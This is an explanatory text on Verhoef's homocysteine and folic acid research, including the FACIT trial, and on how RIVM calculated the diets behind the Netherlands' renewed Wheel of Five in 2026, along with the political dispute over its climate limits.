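Verhoef's doctoral thesis, *Homocysteine, B-vitamins and cardiovascular disease* (1996), brought together studies of Dutch, other European and American groups. In most of the studies, people with more homocysteine had a higher risk of cardiovascular disease. The risk was 20% to 60% higher for every extra 5 micromoles per litre, depending on the study.

A study of stroke gave a less clear result. Verhoef and American colleagues used blood samples from 14,916 male doctors who had never had a stroke or heart attack. They compared 109 men who had an ischaemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked artery, over the next five years with 427 others. After adjustment for other risk factors, men in the top fifth for homocysteine had 1.2 times the odds of a stroke, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 2.0, so the data were consistent with anything from a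 lower risk to a doubled one. Verhoef also studied heart attacks with the Harvard epidemiologists Meir Stampfer and Walter Willett, among others (Verhoef, Stampfer and colleagues, *Homocysteine metabolism and risk of myocardial infarction*).

A study in Rotterdam shows why such associations are hard to interpret. In *The 677C→T mutation in the methylenetetrahydrofolate reductase gene* (1997), Verhoef, Kok and colleagues compared 131 patients with badly narrowed coronary arteries, 87 patients with almost clear arteries and 100 people from the general population. After adjustment for age and sex, homocysteine levels were 9% higher in the first group than in the other two combined. But the first group had also smoked more, and 83% of them had high blood pressure, against 53% and 17% in the other groups. Differences like these could explain the disease even if homocysteine did no harm.

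The researchers also had a better test, based on a gene variant that makes an enzyme in folate metabolism less active. Roughly one in ten participants had two copies of the variant, and they had 36% more homocysteine than people without it. Because people inherit the variant by chance, it should have little to do with whether they smoke. If homocysteine narrows the arteries, people with two copies should be more common among the patients. The shares were almost the same, at 10.0% of the patients and 9.1% of the others, but the study was too small to settle the question, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.5 to 2.4.

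By contrast, *MTHFR 677C→T polymorphism and risk of coronary heart disease* (2002), which pooled data from many such studies, reported a higher risk in people with two copies of the variant, particularly if they had little folate. *Homocysteine and Coronary Heart Disease* (Clarke, Bennett and colleagues, 2012), with Verhoef as fourth author, compared published with unpublished data. In 86 published studies, the variant was associated with 15% higher odds of coronary heart disease. In unpublished data from populations with little folate and no supplements, the odds were 1% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

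Clarke and colleagues, including Verhoef, concluded that moderately raised homocysteine has little or no effect on coronary heart disease, even over a lifetime. This undermined the main hypothesis of Verhoef's thesis. The researchers attributed the earlier results to weak methods or publication bias, in which positive findings are more likely to be published than negative ones.

### The folic acid trial

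In 1996 Verhoef called for large prevention trials. Until the results were known, she advised people to eat more fruit and vegetables and saw no case yet for adding folic acid to food. She then worked on FACIT (Folic Acid and Carotid Intima-media Thickness), a trial of about 820 Dutch men and postmenopausal women aged 50 to 70 with raised homocysteine. Participants took either 800 micrograms of folic acid or a placebo daily for three years.

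The researchers assigned participants to the two groups at random. This spreads smokers, people with high blood pressure and people with unmeasured risk factors roughly evenly over the groups, so a later difference is probably due to the supplement. Jung, Smulders and colleagues (2011) describe the other precautions in *No Effect of Folic Acid Supplementation on Global DNA Methylation*. The capsules looked identical, staff from outside the study labelled the boxes, and participants returned unused capsules so that the researchers could count missed doses.

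The trial mainly tested whether folic acid slows the thickening of the neck artery wall, a sign of atherosclerosis. In *Effect of 3 y of folic acid supplementation*, Durga, Bots and colleagues reported that it had no measurable effect on thickening over three years, although it lowered homocysteine in the blood by 26% compared with placebo. The artery wall thickened by 1.9 micrometres a year with folic acid and 1.3 with placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

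Durga, van Boxtel and colleagues published a more hopeful result from the same trial in The Lancet in 2007, *Effect of 3-year folic acid supplementation on cognitive function in older adults*. Memory and information processing speed changed more favorably with folic acid, with a difference in memory of 0.13 of a standard deviation. The Hospitalist's *Folic Acid May Improve Cognitive Performance* equates this to having the memory of someone 4.7 years younger, which makes a small effect sound large. Verhoef is the last author of both papers, a position usually held by the senior researcher in medical journals.

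The memory result warrants caution. Cognition was a secondary outcome, and the researchers measured five abilities, which increases the chance of a false positive. They also counted an improvement in sensorimotor speed as significant, although its confidence interval just included zero. According to a commentary summarised by GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, the findings may not apply in the United States and Canada, where food already contains added folic acid.

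The evidence on heart attacks is now much stronger. *Folate and global health review series, part 3* cites a pooled analysis of 39,923 people with cardiovascular or serious kidney disease. Those who took folic acid were as likely to have a heart attack as those who did not (relative risk 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.07). Homocysteine may still help to identify people at risk, but lowering it with folic acid does not appear to prevent heart attacks in people who already have these diseases.

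### How RIVM calculated the diets

Food guides rest on both long-term observational studies and randomised trials. The Nutrition Centre, with Verhoef as director, launched its renewed Wheel of Five on 9 April 2026. The ministries of health and agriculture had commissioned the revision. One reason was that the Health Council, the government's scientific advisory body on health, had issued new guidelines on protein sources in December 2025.

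The Nutrition Centre chose the target groups, the food groups and the limits a diet had to meet. RIVM supplied the data and did the calculations, as van Rossum, Sanderman-Nawijn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toelichting op berekeningen en gebruikte data voor de vernieuwde Schijf van Vijf* ("Explanation of calculations and data used for the renewed Wheel of Five"). The centre then turned the results into practical advice.

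RIVM used an optimisation model, which finds the best solution within a set of limits. In this case the best diet was the one closest to what people ate in the national food survey of 2019 to 2021. For a man aged 18 to 50, the limits included:

- **Health:** exactly 2,407 kilocalories a day, the recommended amounts of nutrients and the Health Council's guidelines, such as at least 200 grams of vegetables a day.
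- **Environment:** at most 3.47 kilograms of greenhouse gases (in CO2 equivalents) and 0.801 cubic metres of irrigation water a day.
- **Safety:** maximum amounts of caffeine and six contaminants, including lead, cadmium and the persistent chemicals known as PFAS.
- **Feasibility:** estimates of what people can realistically be expected to eat.

The researchers counted foods in portions and measured changes as percentages, so going from one portion to two counted for more than going from ten to eleven. They ran a linear and a quadratic version of the model. The linear version adds up the differences and can change a few foods a lot. The quadratic version adds up the squares of the differences, which penalizes big changes more heavily and usually spreads the adjustment over more foods.

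The diets are still far from what people eat now. Foods outside the Wheel, such as white bread, processed meat and soft drinks, provide about two thirds of the energy that men aged 18 to 50 consume. In the model, such foods could provide at most 15% of energy, and only if they had no healthier counterpart within the Wheel.

Some of the limits are firmer than others. The greenhouse gas limit is based on a climate target and an expert assumption about how much of the reduction should come from diet. The safety limits also involved choices, so RIVM's description of the diets as "safer" is more accurate than "safe" would be. According to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), no diet can meet its limit for acrylamide, which forms in fried and baked foods, so RIVM used the median of current intake instead. For arsenic, RIVM chose a recent value from a UN expert committee and applied no extra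 safety margin. The resulting limit is 50,000 times as high as the one based on EFSA's value and margin.

When the model could not meet every limit, the researchers loosened them in a fixed order. For adults, they began with feasibility, followed by safety, sustainability and nutrients. They left the Health Council's guidelines until last because these rest on long-term studies and trials. In the standard adult diets with meat and fish, they had to loosen only the limit on acrylamide and, by less than 2%, the limit on greenhouse gases for women aged 70 to 79. The limits were much harder to meet for children aged one to three, for whom the researchers loosened six in one version and nine in the other, including the minimum for iron.

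The model also leaves out links within farming. Dairy cows supply beef as well as milk, but the researchers had no figures for this relationship. If everyone followed the guide, there might be more beef than it allows people to eat.

### What changed for adults

The table compares the new advice with the Health Council's guidelines. The previous amounts are in brackets.

| Food | Health Council, December 2025 | Wheel of Five, April 2026 |
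|---|---|---|
| Meat | At most 200 g of red meat a week, as little processed meat as possible | At most 300 g a week (was 500 g), of which at most 100 g red |
| Cheese | No separate amount; a few portions of varied dairy a day | 20 g a day (was 40 g) |
| Legumes | 250 g a week | 250 g a week |

These are large changes for many people. In the survey, men aged 18 to 50 ate about 760 grams of meat a week, and women of the same age ate about 450. The women ate about 35 grams of legumes a week, so they would have to eat seven times as much.

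The Nutrition Centre took the amount of legumes directly from the Health Council but chose the meat maximum itself. For men aged 18 to 50, the linear version of the model allowed 101 grams of meat a day, almost as much as they eat now, of which no more than 29 grams could be red meat. The quadratic version met the same limits but allowed only 28 grams of meat a day. The Wheel's maximum works out at 43 grams a day, which is closer to the quadratic result.

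In test runs, some of the solutions contained no meat, so the centre required at least 100 grams of red and 100 grams of white meat a week in the diets for meat eaters, even though the Health Council sets no minimum. The published advice sets the maximum for red meat at the same 100 grams a week.

According to van Rossum and colleagues, greenhouse gas emissions from food would fall by about a quarter if everyone followed the calculated diets with meat and fish. Diets that leave out all animal products or most bread make it harder to get enough nutrients.

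### The dispute over climate aims

According to *The Netherlands' Wheel of Five, updated*, an article by the fact-checking organisation Foodfacts, Verhoef says the three aims were combined because health, sustainability and safety are inseparable. This is too strong as a description of the calculation, because the Nutrition Centre set separate limits for each aim and RIVM's researchers loosened them in a fixed order when they clashed. Her statement is better understood as a view of what a food guide is for.

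On 10 April 2026, the day after the launch, Van Meetelen, an MP for the right-wing populist PVV, challenged that view in written questions to the health minister, Hermans. The MP asked whether the Wheel had become a vehicle for climate policy (Van Meetelen and Hermans, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Van Meetelen (PVV) aan de Minister van Volksgezondheid*) and whether the minister agreed that climate ideology should never be packaged as health advice (Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, 2026).

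Hermans replied on 19 May that the Wheel had combined the three aims for some time, and that better data now allowed the Nutrition Centre to integrate them (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The minister added that people remain free to decide what they eat. The reply explains how the centre could include the climate, but not why a guide to healthy eating should do so.

The Wynia's Week opinion piece *De nieuwe Schijf van Vijf is een typisch Nederlands opgeheven vingertje* ("The new Wheel of Five is a typically Dutch wagging finger") raises a better objection. It compares the Wheel with French advice, which leaves more room for personal and cultural preferences, and raises the question of how two countries can differ so much if they use the same science. They can because science alone does not determine a food guide, as the two results for men's meat consumption show.

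The piece also mentions that ministries fund the Nutrition Centre and that Verhoef led the Labour group on Lansingerland's council until 2023. The funding is a fair reason to look closely at the centre's choices, especially because the same ministries commissioned the revision. Her party membership is a weak argument because it is not evidence of an error in the calculation.

RIVM published its full account on 17 June, more than two months after the launch, with an English summary (*Explanation of calculations and data used for the renewed Wheel of Five*, 2026). The next day, MPs Van Groningen and Lohman tabled a motion on the subject (*Motie van de leden Van Groningen en Lohman*, 2026). The motion cites the Nutrition Centre's position that the Wheel meets the Health Council's guidelines and that health is its primary starting point. It also describes sustainability and safety as conditions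 around that core.

The order in which RIVM loosened the limits supports the centre on this point. But the critics are right that the new advice goes beyond the Health Council's, since its maximum for red meat is half the council's. RIVM's overview of its calculations does not include a diet without environmental limits. Such a diet would show how much of the reduction in meat and cheese is for health and how much is for the climate.
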